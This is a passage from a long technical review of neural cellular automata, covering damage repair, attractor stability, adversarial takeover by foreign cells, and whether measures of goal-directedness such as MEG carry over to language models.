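Some NCAs learn a kind of image instead of one particular image. *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* describes training on textures such as zebra stripes, with a loss that compares general appearance and doesn't require an exact copy. A rule trained this way can fill a hole with new stripes that look like the rest.

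Spitznagel and Keuper erased half of a lace-like texture after 150 steps. With learned 3×3 filters, the texture's recovery was 96.4 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for emojis. The texture's recovery reached 99.9 per cent with the widest view. The texture and emoji scores are not strictly comparable, because the distances used to calculate them measure different things. Restoring the texture is also easier, because any patch of lace can fill the gap, whereas an emoji's eye must go in one place.

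Their experiment with photographs of faces is the most interesting one for asking where a target is stored. They first trained a network to compress images, then trained an NCA to fill in masked patches of the compressed versions. No single face could be the target, so the surviving parts of each photograph had to influence what the rule put in the gap. The evidence is a set of example images in which missing features gradually appear, and it doesn't establish whether the NCA recovers a person's own features or supplies plausible ones.

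In a further experiment, a single rule grew handwritten digits, and the colour of the seed determined which digit appeared. A separate classifier recognised every digit correctly. The state of the grid therefore determined the target, with no label broadcast to the cells. This system would suit the test proposed earlier, in which two patterns under one rule suffer the same damage. Half of an 8 would have to regrow into an 8, and half of a 3 into a 3, long after the seed had disappeared into the pattern.

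### Bricks that detect missing neighbours

Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) implemented NCAs in hardware in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*. Each brick is a cube with a small computer inside. All the cubes run the same network, and each exchanges messages only with the cubes touching its faces. The researchers built a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table from up to 197 cubes. In every trial without faults, all the cubes settled on the correct kind of object within about three minutes.

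To handle damage, the researchers trained a different version on simulated objects with pieces missing. Each cell receives an encoding of the complete shape and has to indicate whether a neighbour is missing and, if so, in which of six directions. This version was right more than 90 per cent of the time. To test recovery, the researchers started from a small cluster of cells and kept adding cells in the directions the existing ones indicated, until no cell indicated damage.

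Most shapes came back with high accuracy, although training had never included such small clusters. Recovery ranged from 0.64 for houses to 0.95 for boats with the largest network, and from 0.21 to 0.68 with the smallest. The training set contained only six houses, which may explain their low score. Guitars scored only 0.67 with the largest network, although there were 68 of them. Their narrow neck may be the problem, since a single faulty cube there could cut communication between the two ends in the hardware tests.

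This design resembles a thermostat more than the lizard does. It has an explicit description of the desired state, a measured deviation from that state and a correction that reduces the deviation. Changing the description changes what it builds. But the cells only indicate where a part is missing, and something else has to add it. The physical cubes cannot move, and Moreno and colleagues leave active self-repair to future work.

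### Connections between distant cells

Information in an ordinary NCA moves at most one cell per step, so damage on one side of a large pattern takes many steps to affect the other. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) added a few brain-inspired links between distant cells. They trained NCAs to turn random starting states on a 16-by-16 grid into a smiley face. Flint's control question uses the same picture, but here training could adjust the rule.

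All the designs learned to match at least 98 per cent of the picture. The long-range links reduced the average training needed from 658 to 454 episodes when cells sensed a 3×3 neighbourhood, and from 384 to 301 when they sensed a 5×5 neighbourhood. On a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the links lowered the share of successful training runs from 84 to 77 per cent.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues' smiley-face experiment measured the speed of learning. They scored the picture after 35 steps and did not erase any of it, so the experiment did not test their description of the design as damage-tolerant. Long-range links might well speed up repair, but testing this would require damaging a finished pattern.

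### Pursuing a target or completing a memorised picture

A sceptic could describe the lizard's regrowth as the completion of a memorised picture. The target is in the loss, training transfers it to the weights, and a different target usually requires new training. The rule's weights, about 8,000 in all, have room for the picture, because most of the 16,384 numbers in a 64-by-64 image with four visible channels are blank background. Under the earlier test, which locates a pattern's target by editing the pattern, the lizard's target is almost certainly in the rule, because pool training rewards the removal of any departure from the picture.

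The weights do not store the picture as a grid of colours, however. When Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated the Sobel filters of a trained rule, the same weights grew a rotated version of the pattern, whereas a stored grid would not have rotated. The rule is closer to a set of instructions for how a cell should respond to the slopes it senses, and the picture emerges when many cells follow them.

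Every cell carries the whole rule, and with it the information about what a lizard looks like, but a cell next to a wound has no record of its position. It has to infer from its neighbours whether it belongs to a tail or a foot, and growth has to stop at the right place. Since a random half of the cells skip each update, two repairs of the same wound never follow quite the same route. The regrowth shows several of the marks of goal-directedness that Heylighen reviews, including reaching the same shape from different starting states and by different routes, and making smaller corrections as the error shrinks.

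Memorising a target also doesn't prevent a system from pursuing it. A thermostat stores its set temperature, and we don't conclude that it merely completes a memorised temperature. The objection is stronger as a claim that these systems reach their targets only from situations covered in training. A system that pursues a target should reach it from other situations too, and the evidence on this is mixed. Rules trained on circular holes also repaired rectangular ones, and the bricks rebuilt objects from tiny clusters. But the untrained caterpillar regained under a third of its blocks, and the soft robots did not regrow at all under their original rules.

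A more basic difference between the lizard and a Lenia creature is that the lizard's tail doesn't help the rest of it persist, except insofar as training has made tailless lizards unstable. An Orbium that loses its form usually disappears, so recovering its form is part of how it survives. The researchers could have trained the same network to maintain a lizard without a tail and to remove any tail that appeared. The cart-pole grid is an intermediate case, because damage to its arrangement makes the pole fall, but the fall doesn't harm the grid.

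## What happens inside a trained neural cellular automaton during repair

The regrowth experiments measured only the visible pattern. Some researchers have since tracked all sixteen of the lizard's channels, including the twelve hidden ones, through damage and repair. Others have altered the cells' states or the rule's weights to see which alterations change the form that grows. Their results bear on whether a trained automaton stores a target form or only has a rule whose dynamics lead to that form.

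### A still picture made of moving cells

Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether the finished lizard is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. They trained three versions of the lizard automaton that differed only in their random starting weights. Training used a pool and deliberate damage as usual, but every cell updated at every step, so the grid was deterministic and any remaining movement had to come from the rule.

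After letting each version settle for thousands of steps, they measured its stability with Lyapunov exponents. The method runs two nearly identical copies of the grid side by side and tracks the gap between them:

```
gap after t steps ≈ starting gap × e^(λt)
```

If the exponent λ is positive, tiny differences grow and the system is chaotic. If λ is −0.005, they halve about every 139 steps. An exponent of zero typically means the state is circling a loop, because a copy nudged forward along the loop stays the same distance ahead. A system has one exponent for each independent direction in which it can be nudged, and the largest determines its stability.

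Kvalsund and Stovold also split the movement into its frequencies. Periodic motion has one basic frequency, while quasi-periodic motion has several that share no common period, so it never repeats exactly.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.0 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| Basic frequencies | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretation | Periodic | Quasi-periodic | Quasi-periodic |

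None of the three was a fixed point or showed signs of chaos. The movement was too small to see. Version 1's loop was about 0.017 across, while the visible channels range from 0 to 1.

The quasi-periodic readings are less secure than the periodic one, because quasi-periodic motion should have exponents of zero and neither version 2 nor version 3 has any. To check whether the oscillation was slowly dying away, the researchers ran both versions for 60,000 steps. The size of the movement varied by less than 0.3 per cent, with no downward trend. An oscillation with an exponent of −0.005 per step would have shrunk more than 20,000-fold in the first 2,000 steps, so they attribute the missing zeros to numerical error. But versions 2 and 3 could also be long, complicated cycles, because when time moves in whole steps, a cycle that repeats exactly also has only negative exponents.

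Kvalsund and Stovold traced the oscillation through training only for version 3, where it appeared early. Version 3 had no attractor after 1,000 rounds but had a loop by 2,000. The loop's largest exponent was very close to zero at that point and became clearly negative only later.

### Damage can leave a hidden trace

When the researchers added faint noise to the living cells of versions 1 and 3, both returned to their original attractors. When they then erased circles like those used in training, the picture came back every time, but the hidden state did not always return to where it had been.

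In version 1, some damaged grids settled on a second loop whose centre was 0.6 from the original's, about 35 times the original loop's width. A grid that did return ended up only 0.0009 away. In version 3, the second destination was 1.7 away and had a different shape. Kvalsund and Stovold think these may be separate attractors, since many hidden states are compatible with the same picture. They followed each grid for only 1,500 steps after the damage, so they have not ruled out slow movement within the original basin.

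A repaired lizard regains its visible pattern, but its hidden channels may still differ from those of a lizard that was never damaged. This resembles the partial equifinality of Lenia creatures, which regain their shape but not their heading. Whether the difference in hidden channels matters is unknown. One could test this by damaging a lizard on the second loop again and comparing its recovery with that of a lizard on the original loop.

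### Most of the body takes part

In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained eight lizard automata, usually letting each cell update with a probability of 0.8. The cells never came to rest, even when every cell updated at every step. The busiest cells varied about 100 times as much as the quietest and clustered in a few spots, mostly near the body's edges and protrusions. The paper calls these spots fluctuation cores.

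These spots were not where the lizard recovered worst from a disturbance. Disturbing each cell in turn left an error after recovery that had a correlation of 0.64 with the size of the cell's values, but only 0.33 with how much those values fluctuated.

The researchers then erased a circle with a radius of five cells. The state of the whole grid jumped away from its usual region and took hundreds of steps to return. Cells far from the wound changed too, some only after a delay.

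To test whether this distant activity helps, Masumori and colleagues drew a larger circle around the wound and blocked only small updates in the cells outside it, those with an average size of 0.01 or less. Repair was significantly worse until the circle had a radius of 14 cells, enough to include about 74 per cent of the living cells.

The researchers conclude that small fluctuations contribute to repair. The experiment shows that repair is worse when distant cells cannot make small changes, but those changes could just as easily be corrections as fluctuations. A useful control would be to block the same updates in an undamaged lizard to see whether the restriction alone harms the picture.

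Masumori and colleagues also describe the lizard as precarious, the term that Barandiaran and colleagues apply to a bacterium that must keep working to exist. The term does not fit the automaton, because each update only adds a change to a cell's current values. Updates help the lizard recover from damage, but if they all stopped, an undisturbed lizard would stay exactly as it was.

### Measuring information during repair

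Transfer entropy measures how much one cell's present state helps to predict another cell's next state, beyond what the second cell's own present state already reveals:

```
TE(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]
```

Here x and y are the present states of cells X and Y, and y′ is Y's next state. Suppose X is a fresh coin toss at every step and Y always copies X's last toss. Knowing X's present state then removes all uncertainty about Y's next state, so the transfer entropy is one bit. If Y instead alternates between heads and tails, its own present state determines its next one, so the transfer entropy is zero.

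Masumori and colleagues sorted each channel's values into eight ranges and compared neighbouring cells during the first 20 steps after each of 100 wounds. For each cell, they drew an arrow in the direction in which its influence on prediction was strongest. In undamaged lizards, the arrows tended to point outward from the fluctuation cores. After damage, they pointed towards the wound in a ring just outside it and away from the wound farther out. The pattern was similar with four or sixteen ranges, and for automata trained to grow a butterfly, a fish and a T. rex.

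Masumori and colleagues warn that these arrows do not establish causes. Neighbouring cells sense overlapping surroundings, so one cell's changes may predict the other's because both respond to a third cell. Regrowth from the edge of a wound should also produce inward arrows, because cells at the edge change before those inside it.

A second set of measures concerns how several inputs jointly predict an outcome. Paul Williams and Randall Beer, who also mapped the glider's cognitive domain, introduced the method in 2010. It divides the information into redundancy, which any of the inputs provides alone, unique information, which only one provides, and synergy, which appears only when the inputs are combined. Two coins illustrate the difference:

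| Coins A and B | Target | One bit of |
|---|---|---|
| B always matches A | A's result | Redundancy |
| B is unrelated to A | A's result | Unique information |
| B is unrelated to A | Whether A and B match | Synergy |

In the last row, neither coin alone says anything about the target, but together they determine it.

The analysis treated each cell's own value and the horizontal and vertical slopes it senses as inputs, and the cell's next change as the target. In undamaged lizards, the largest component was synergy, the information about the next change that is available only from the inputs in combination. During recovery, redundancy, the information about that change that the inputs share, rose while synergy and unique information fell. These differences were statistically significant across the eight automata.

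Masumori and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes repair more tolerant of errors. The overlap could also be a side effect of the wound, which disturbs all three inputs at once and so makes them more alike. One could distinguish these explanations by adding noise to one input during repair and checking whether the others compensate.

The shift away from synergy applies only to these three inputs. Between pairs of channels within the same cell, redundancy, unique information and synergy all rose after damage, and synergy remained the largest. The results therefore do not show that repair makes the automaton less integrated in general.

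### Foreign cells and altered states

To learn which parts of the system determine the final form, researchers have to interfere with it rather than only measure it undisturbed. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) did so in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* by adding cells that followed a different rule. They trained the new rule while keeping the original one fixed, so the added cells could affect the others only through the states that neighbours sense.

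The first experiment used an automaton whose cells form a handwritten digit and must agree on which digit it is. The researchers added foreign cells trained to make the whole group settle on "eight". In training, one cell in ten was foreign, but one in a hundred was often enough. When the researchers removed the foreign cells, most digits returned to the correct answer.

The lizard was much harder to change than the digits. With 10 per cent foreign cells, the tail sometimes disappeared and sometimes only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Turning the lizard red took 60 per cent, and the result did not last. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that this is because a digit's cells must be able to change their classification at any time, since the digit may change outside the area they sense, whereas the lizard's cells never have to form anything else. If this is right, the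 property that makes a system easy to retarget also makes it easier to subvert.

The researchers then left all the cells in place and altered their states. At every step, they multiplied each living cell's 16 channel values by the same 16-by-16 matrix, which can amplify some combinations of channels and suppress others. They trained matrices that removed the lizard's tail or legs or changed its colour. Removing the head also removed the white markings on the back, perhaps because both depend on the same combination of channels.

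The strength of the alteration is adjustable:

```
A_k = k·A + (1 − k)·I
```

The coefficient k sets the mix of the trained matrix A and the identity matrix I, which leaves every value unchanged. With the matrix for removing the tail, k = 1 removed it, k = 0 had no effect, and a negative k produced a longer tail. Even lower values made the lizard grow without limit. Combining the matrices for removing the tail and a leg nearly produced the intended form, but the lizard also drifted vertically.

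When the researchers stopped applying the matrix, the tail grew back, so the altered states did not hold a new target. Applying a matrix at every step in effect adds to the rule.

### A new rule takes over the body

In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) let foreign cells multiply. The original and foreign cells each have their own alpha channel, which determines whether a cell is alive. New cells can grow only next to living cells of their own type, and neither type can directly change the other's alpha. Where both types grow into the same place, the cell follows the average of the two rules. To spread, the foreign cells must change the shared channels so that the original cells die under their own rule.

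The researchers inserted a two-by-two block of foreign cells at a random place in a finished pattern. Their training loss penalised both differences from the new picture and the survival of original cells, because without the second penalty the foreign cells never spread. The foreign cells took over the whole body and turned a green lizard red, removed its tail, or turned a bug into a butterfly.

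Inserting foreign cells also stabilised patterns that fall apart after reaching their target. A three-by-three block was enough for a lizard that would otherwise have begun to decay about 140 steps after the insertion. A butterfly that decayed sooner needed 3 per cent of its cells to be foreign, and a firework that exploded needed about half the cells to be foreign. Fewer foreign cells seem to be needed when there is more time before the decay.

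In each of these cases, the original rule's cells die and another rule maintains the new form, so the original rule does not acquire a new target. The two rules can have similar weights, however. When Cavuoti and colleagues penalized differences from the original weights, they found similar rules that still produced a red lizard, although the differences had to be larger when they started with fewer foreign cells.

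This study extends the 2021 attacks and shares two researchers with that work, so it is not an independent replication. Later work has tended to treat the attacks as ways to steer automata rather than as threats. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi, 2022), for example, cites them as earlier work on guiding self-organising systems. An obvious defence would be to include foreign cells in the original training, much as training with erased circles improves regrowth.

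### Changing a few directions in the weights

Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, changed the weights of the rule that all the cells share, rather than the cells' states. They wanted to know whether a small, reusable change in the weights could produce an orderly change in the grown form, such as making it wider. They call these weight changes "regulatory handles".

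They first trained a base network together with a separate adjustment for each of 120 emojis. Starting from the automaton that grows a blue fish, they trained two further adjustments, one for width and one for height. Each is "rank-one", meaning that the change to a layer of weights is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. For a layer with 96 inputs and 96 outputs, this takes 192 numbers instead of 9,216. Over both layers, each adjustment has 320 numbers, or 2.6 per cent of the network's 12,416 parameters. The weights are then:

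```
weights = base + emoji + c·log(w)·X + c·log(h)·Y
```

X and Y are the width and height adjustments, w and h are the factors by which the form should stretch, and c is a constant. When w = 1, the logarithm is zero and the width stays the same. Widening the fish by a third and narrowing it by a quarter use X values of equal size and opposite sign, because 4/3 and 3/4 are reciprocals.

The researchers trained these adjustments on 25 combinations of width and height, and the adjustments also worked for sizes outside the training set. When they added the same adjustments to the automata for other emojis without further training, a lizard and a fire extinguisher stretched as intended and largely kept their internal details. This transfer works only between automata built on the same base network, because separately trained networks can have entirely different arrangements of weights even if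 they grow the same picture.

Hartl and colleagues also trained about 25,000 emoji adjustments on the same base and looked for the directions in which the weights varied most. The two strongest correlated with the emojis' width (−0.71) and height (−0.73). Moving the weights along other directions added the black outline typical of one emoji designer's style, or split a form into two copies side by side. The size directions also changed brightness, and the outline direction also shrank the form.

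The method did not work for repair. None of these automata had been trained to regenerate, and a small adjustment to one of them did not significantly improve its regeneration. Training a new adjustment with damage did improve one emoji's regrowth. But when the researchers took the difference between this adjustment and the emoji's original one and added it to another emoji's automaton, the result was largely dysfunctional.

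### Is there a stored target?

None of these studies found anything in the lizard comparable to a thermostat's set temperature, which you can read without running the heating and change without affecting anything else.

The cell states seem unlikely to store the target form. They keep changing while the image stays the same, they can settle into a different cycle after damage, and the lizard's tail regrows once the matrix that removed it is no longer applied. The cells do hold information about the lizard, since a wound heals from what remains around it, but changing that information has not produced a new form that maintains itself.

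The weights must contain what distinguishes a lizard from a fish, and Hartl and colleagues have shown that some of this can be read from them. One direction in the weights has a correlation of 0.71 with width across emojis. It accounts for about half of the variation, so one can roughly estimate an emoji's width without growing it. Finer details are much harder to locate, and rebuilding an automaton accurately took thousands of its strongest directions. Adjusting the weights along the width direction changes an emoji's width relative to its current value, but doesn't specify any particular form.

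Some automata do have a target that is easy to read and change, because their designers supply it through the cell states. Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi give the cells an encoding of the target during growth, and in the digit experiment described earlier, the colour of the seed selects the digit. These signals select among forms, but how to grow each one is still encoded in the weights.

The evidence therefore suggests that the lizard automaton reaches its final picture through the dynamics of its rule rather than by using a separate description of that picture. Changing the weights can still alter some broad features of the result. A harder test would be to apply the width adjustment to an automaton trained to regenerate, let it grow a wide lizard, and cut off the tail. If the lizard regrew to its new width, the adjustment would have changed what the automaton restores as well as what it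 first grows.

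## Whether findings carry over to trained neural networks

The lizard automaton is a trained neural network, so findings about it already apply to one such network. It is harder to know whether they also apply to far larger networks that do other work, such as language models.

### What a neural cellular automaton shares with larger networks

An NCA is in effect a recurrent convolutional network trained by gradient descent. It applies the same rule to every cell's neighbourhood, as a convolutional network does to the pixels of an image, and takes its own output as its next input, as a recurrent network does. Life has no training process whose aims one could compare with the results, because Conway chose its rule by hand.

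People who study larger networks want to know whether a trained tendency persists outside the training conditions, where in the network the target lies, and whether inputs can redirect it. Researchers have investigated all three questions in NCAs. Persistence needs a separate test. When Mordvintsev and colleagues trained patterns only to grow, some later died out and others kept growing, which nobody could have predicted from their training scores.

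Even if the lizard is not typical of trained networks, it shows that a trained network can reliably return to a target without containing an easily readable description of it. Failing to find a stored goal in a larger network is therefore not enough to conclude that the network has no goal. The lizard is not evidence of how often larger networks work this way.

In the preprint of their work on obstacles, Hamon and colleagues suggest that worlds like theirs could inform the debate about agency in "much bigger models". They argue that the boundary between an AI system and its environment is blurring as companies connect language models to users and the web. In Lenia, too, a pattern has no boundary except the one it maintains, and the system is small enough to study in full. They ran all their experiments in Lenia, so they did not test the suggestion, and they say that transferring insights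 to very large AI systems is far from trivial.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An NCA trained to grow a lizard typically has one target, and changing it usually requires new training, whereas a language model can be given a new task in a prompt. Some NCAs accept a label or a coloured seed, but even these can't produce a new emoji from a description.

An NCA's design also includes no step that compares possible futures. Each cell computes its next change from its present surroundings. The NCA's weights stay fixed during a run, as a language model's usually do, but a language model can pick up a new rule from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). The lizard can regrow its tail without this ability because its rule already determines what it restores. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that find a new route to a goal when someone blocks the old one. A regrown tail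 is weak evidence about such behavior because training has already shaped the responses that produce the repair.

The lizard is also much smaller, with about 8,000 weights compared with 20 billion in a medium-sized language model. Researchers could measure how the lizard's whole state responds to tiny disturbances, which would be much harder in the larger model. But even a small automaton can be hard to interpret. Hartl and colleagues needed thousands of directions in the weights to rebuild one accurately.

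The most important difference may be that the designer of an NCA chooses its target, whereas people worry about larger networks having goals that nobody chose. The cart-pole automaton is a little closer to that case, since its cells settled into an arrangement that no designer had specified, but its designers did specify the task.

These differences weaken the argument that a larger network will behave as an NCA does. NCAs are still useful for checking methods, and it helps that the designer knows what the NCA was trained to do. If someone proposes a measure of goal-directedness for networks whose goals are unknown, they can test it on a lizard automaton. They can check whether the measure finds the known target, gives a lower score to the same network with random weights, and distinguishes a lizard that persists from one that only grows. A measure that fails these checks deserves little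 trust elsewhere, though one that passes may still fail on a larger network.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one candidate for such a check, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

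The goal takes the form of a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each outcome. To predict behaviour from it, one needs a model of how a system with that goal would act. MacDermott and colleagues do not assume that the system is good at pursuing its goal. For every level of average utility that the system could reach, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form:

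```
π*(d | s) = exp( β·U(d, s) ) / Σ exp( β·U(d′, s) )
```

Here s is what the system observes, d is the option it takes, U(d, s) is the average utility of that option, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The measure is then:

```
MEG = max over π* of the average of Σ [ log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ]
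```

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each, and the average is over what the system actually does. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy has β = log 2, since exp(β) is then 2 and exp(−β) is ½, and 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

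| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because a fixed aversion also makes behaviour predictable. They mention that the score could be made negative in such cases.

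MEG provably stays the same when the utilities are rescaled, and is zero if the decisions cannot affect the utility. In the version of Flow-Lenia without decay, nothing a creature does can change the total amount of matter, so its MEG for keeping that total constant is zero. This agrees with the earlier objection that such survival is too easy to count as robustness.

When the goal is unknown, researchers can search over many utility functions and keep the highest score. The researchers tested both this search and the score for a known goal in a small grid world where wind pushes an agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The search still gave a high score, because the best agent always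 headed for the nearest goal square and so looked as if that square were its only goal.

### Trying the measure on a block

MacDermott and colleagues did not test any cellular automata. They cite a 2016 proposal by Oesterheld that combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem in cellular automata but gave no specific models of how a goal-directed system would behave. A rough version of MacDermott and colleagues' measure is easy to work out by hand for the block in Conway's Game of Life.

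Treat the block's next state as a single decision with two options, whole or not whole, and give the whole block a utility of +1 and anything else −1. Since the block recovers only from the loss of a single cell, its score depends on how an experimenter damages it:

| Damage | Share repaired | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always one cell | 100% | 0.69 |
| One cell half the time, more cells otherwise | 50% | 0 |
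| Each of the 15 possible erasures equally often | 27% | 0.11, as an aversion to being whole |

The pattern and the rule are the same in every row, yet the score ranges from the maximum to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour under the conditions that actually occur, so a change of conditions can alter the score. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit one set of conditions. For a cellular automaton, it would be reasonable to report MEG across a range of disturbances, as Beer did with survival.

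The first row also shows that a high score does not imply agency. A block that always loses one cell scores as high as a mouse that always finds the cheese. The measure does not test whether anything inside the system anticipates what will happen, or whether the goal belongs to the pattern or to the rule.

Applying MEG to the lizard would be harder. An experimenter first has to choose what counts as a decision. If each cell decides for itself, the lizard consists of many agents whose best choices depend on one another. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, point out that MEG assumes a single agent, and that even with two mice pursuing one piece of cheese, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the whole grid is one agent, it has an enormous number of options at every step.

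The choice of outcome matters as much. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score with respect to its own actions if the range of utility functions is wide enough. In an automaton, a cell's action is a change in its own state, so the actions and the outcome are nearly the same thing. If the utility function rewarded the exact history of the grid, any deterministic rule would get the maximum score, including the Game of Life's. A utility function that rewards only the final visible picture avoids this, but it would predict individual updates poorly because many sequences of updates lead to the same picture.

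Automata have a practical advantage here, because calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, and an automaton's rule is trivial to replace. A very small NCA with a few possible states per cell would be a sensible start.

### Goal-directedness in language models

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to the internal states of neural networks. They say that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its output text would not be very insightful, because the text is the model's own action. Later work on language models has used other measures.

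*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers a model's capabilities from subtasks, then compares its performance on a larger task with what those capabilities would allow. A model falls short of its ability if, for example, it can take measurements and average them but stops after two measurements when an accurate result requires twenty. Most of the models evaluated were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

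This measure is hard to check on an NCA. When a lizard pattern fails to regrow its tail, the failure doesn't show whether it could have done so, and no obvious subtask would test that ability separately. Distinguishing ability from effort seems to require a system with more varied skills, so small automata can test only some of the measures that matter for language models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the NCA studies. It placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid world where it had to navigate to a goal, and combined behavioural tests with probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal states. The agent's behaviour varied systematically with task difficulty and was robust to changes unrelated to the goal. The agent also succeeded when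 it had to complete subgoals first, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals biased it.

The probes showed that the model encodes the locations of the agent and the goal. Before the model reasoned, its states also contained information about longer plans, but afterwards they mainly encoded the next action. Researchers have found no comparable description of the target in the lizard. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a goal square is part of the scene the model has to describe, and a network could encode its location without pursuing it. Still, the two cases suggest that trained networks can represent targets in very different ways, so the lizard is a poor guide to how a language model represents them.

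### A Lenia growth curve inside a language model

Kayama (2026), in *Semantic Lenia*, tried to connect the two fields directly. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and picks the next token at random, favouring those with higher scores. Kayama adjusts the scores with a curve like the one that controls growth in Lenia:

```
U = ( cos(c, k) + 1 ) / 2

G(U) = 0                                  if U < m − 1.18 s
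G(U) = 2 exp( −(U − m)² / (2s²) ) − 1     otherwise

new score of token i = old score + α · G(U) · cos(wᵢ, k)
```

The vector c is the model's internal state just before it picks a token, and wᵢ is the vector that represents token i. The vector k is the average direction of five target words, such as "computer", "memory" and "algorithm". The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, so U is high when the text is close to the target concept. The number α sets the strength of the intervention. With α = 30 and G = 1, if one token's cosine with k is 0.1 higher than another's, its score rises by 3 points relative to the other's. At the sampling temperature Kayama used (0.8), this multiplies its odds relative to the other token by about 43.

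Little of Lenia remains without a grid or neighbouring cells, and with a single direction in the model's vector space replacing the ring-shaped kernel. Kayama uses "semantic soliton" to mean a stretch of text whose U stays within a certain range.

Kayama describes the result as homeostasis, in which the loop attracts text that has drifted away from the concept and repels text that has come too close. The equations only partly do this. When U is above m + 1.18s, G is negative and the intervention pushes the text away from the concept. Just below that value, it pulls the text closer. But when U is below m − 1.18s, G is zero and the intervention does not pull the text back.

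Most of the experiments continued the phrase "The secret to a happy life is a lot like" while steering towards computers. A second prompt compared the brain to a symphony. Kayama ran 779 combinations of m and s for each map of the results, using Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B with up to 80 tokens of text, and Llama-3.1-70B with up to 150. For the largest model, the reported examples are easier to interpret with the value of U at which the force reverses, which follows from m and s:

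| α | m | s | Force reverses at U | What the text did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.490 | 0.030 | 0.525 | Blended the two subjects |
| 30 | 0.495 | 0.025 | 0.524 | Blended the two subjects |
| 50 | 0.460 | 0.055 | 0.525 | Blended the two subjects |
| 50 | 0.460 | 0.060 | 0.531 | Stuck to literal talk about computers |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.080 | 0.504 | Moved to a third subject |
| 50 | 0.490 | 0.030 | 0.525 | Repeated itself |

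The three successful blends have different values of m and s but almost the same reversal point. We would expect this if the text settles where the force changes sign, but six selected settings are too few to establish it. The reversal point alone does not ensure a successful blend, since a strong force with a narrow curve still produced a loop in the last row. In either case, the experimenter chooses the target words and the level, and the language model generates the fluent text.

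The main evidence for the method is a comparison with linear steering, which adds the same push towards the concept at every step. On the largest model with α = 50, linear steering collapsed into repetition at once, and only 7 per cent of its three-token sequences were distinct. The best blend lasted all 150 tokens without collapsing, with 98 per cent distinct, but so did the unsteered model, with 91 per cent. The feedback therefore prevents damage that strong steering causes. Kayama chose the blend's settings after a broad search, whereas the table gives linear steering only at full strength. A fairer comparison would also search for the best strength of linear steering.

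The criteria for sorting texts into types are also inconsistent. They rely on the variance of the model's surprise from token to token. The main text treats a variance below 10 as a sign of repetitive loops, but the table of definitions requires a variance of at most 10 for the successful blends.

Kayama also ran the same 779 settings of the 8B model on two kinds of graphics processor, whose rounding differs slightly. The text differed in 146 cases, or 19 per cent, mostly near the borders between types of behaviour, but the overall map stayed similar. All runs used one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the map would stay the same with a different one. In preliminary runs of up to 800 tokens, the blends gradually decayed into repetition.

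None of these experiments tests agency. They vary the strength and shape of the intervention, but do not disturb a text partway through to see whether it recovers. One could insert an unrelated paragraph after 50 tokens and check whether the blend returns. If it did, the controller would be largely responsible, and it acts on the language model from outside, like a thermostat. The work shows that an equation from Lenia can regulate a language model's output, but not that any findings about Lenia creatures hold for language models.

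### Automata as training data

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used NCAs to generate training data for a language model. They first trained the model to predict what the automata would do, and then trained it on text as usual.

They made the data as follows:

1. A program gives a small neural network random weights and uses it as the rule for a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. Nobody trains this network.
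2. It fills the grid at random and runs the rule.
3. It compresses the record of the run with gzip, a standard compression program, and keeps the run only if the compressed version is more than half the original size. This discards runs that are too regular.
4. It cuts each grid into 36 squares of four cells. A square has 10⁴ possible contents, so each becomes one of 10,000 tokens.

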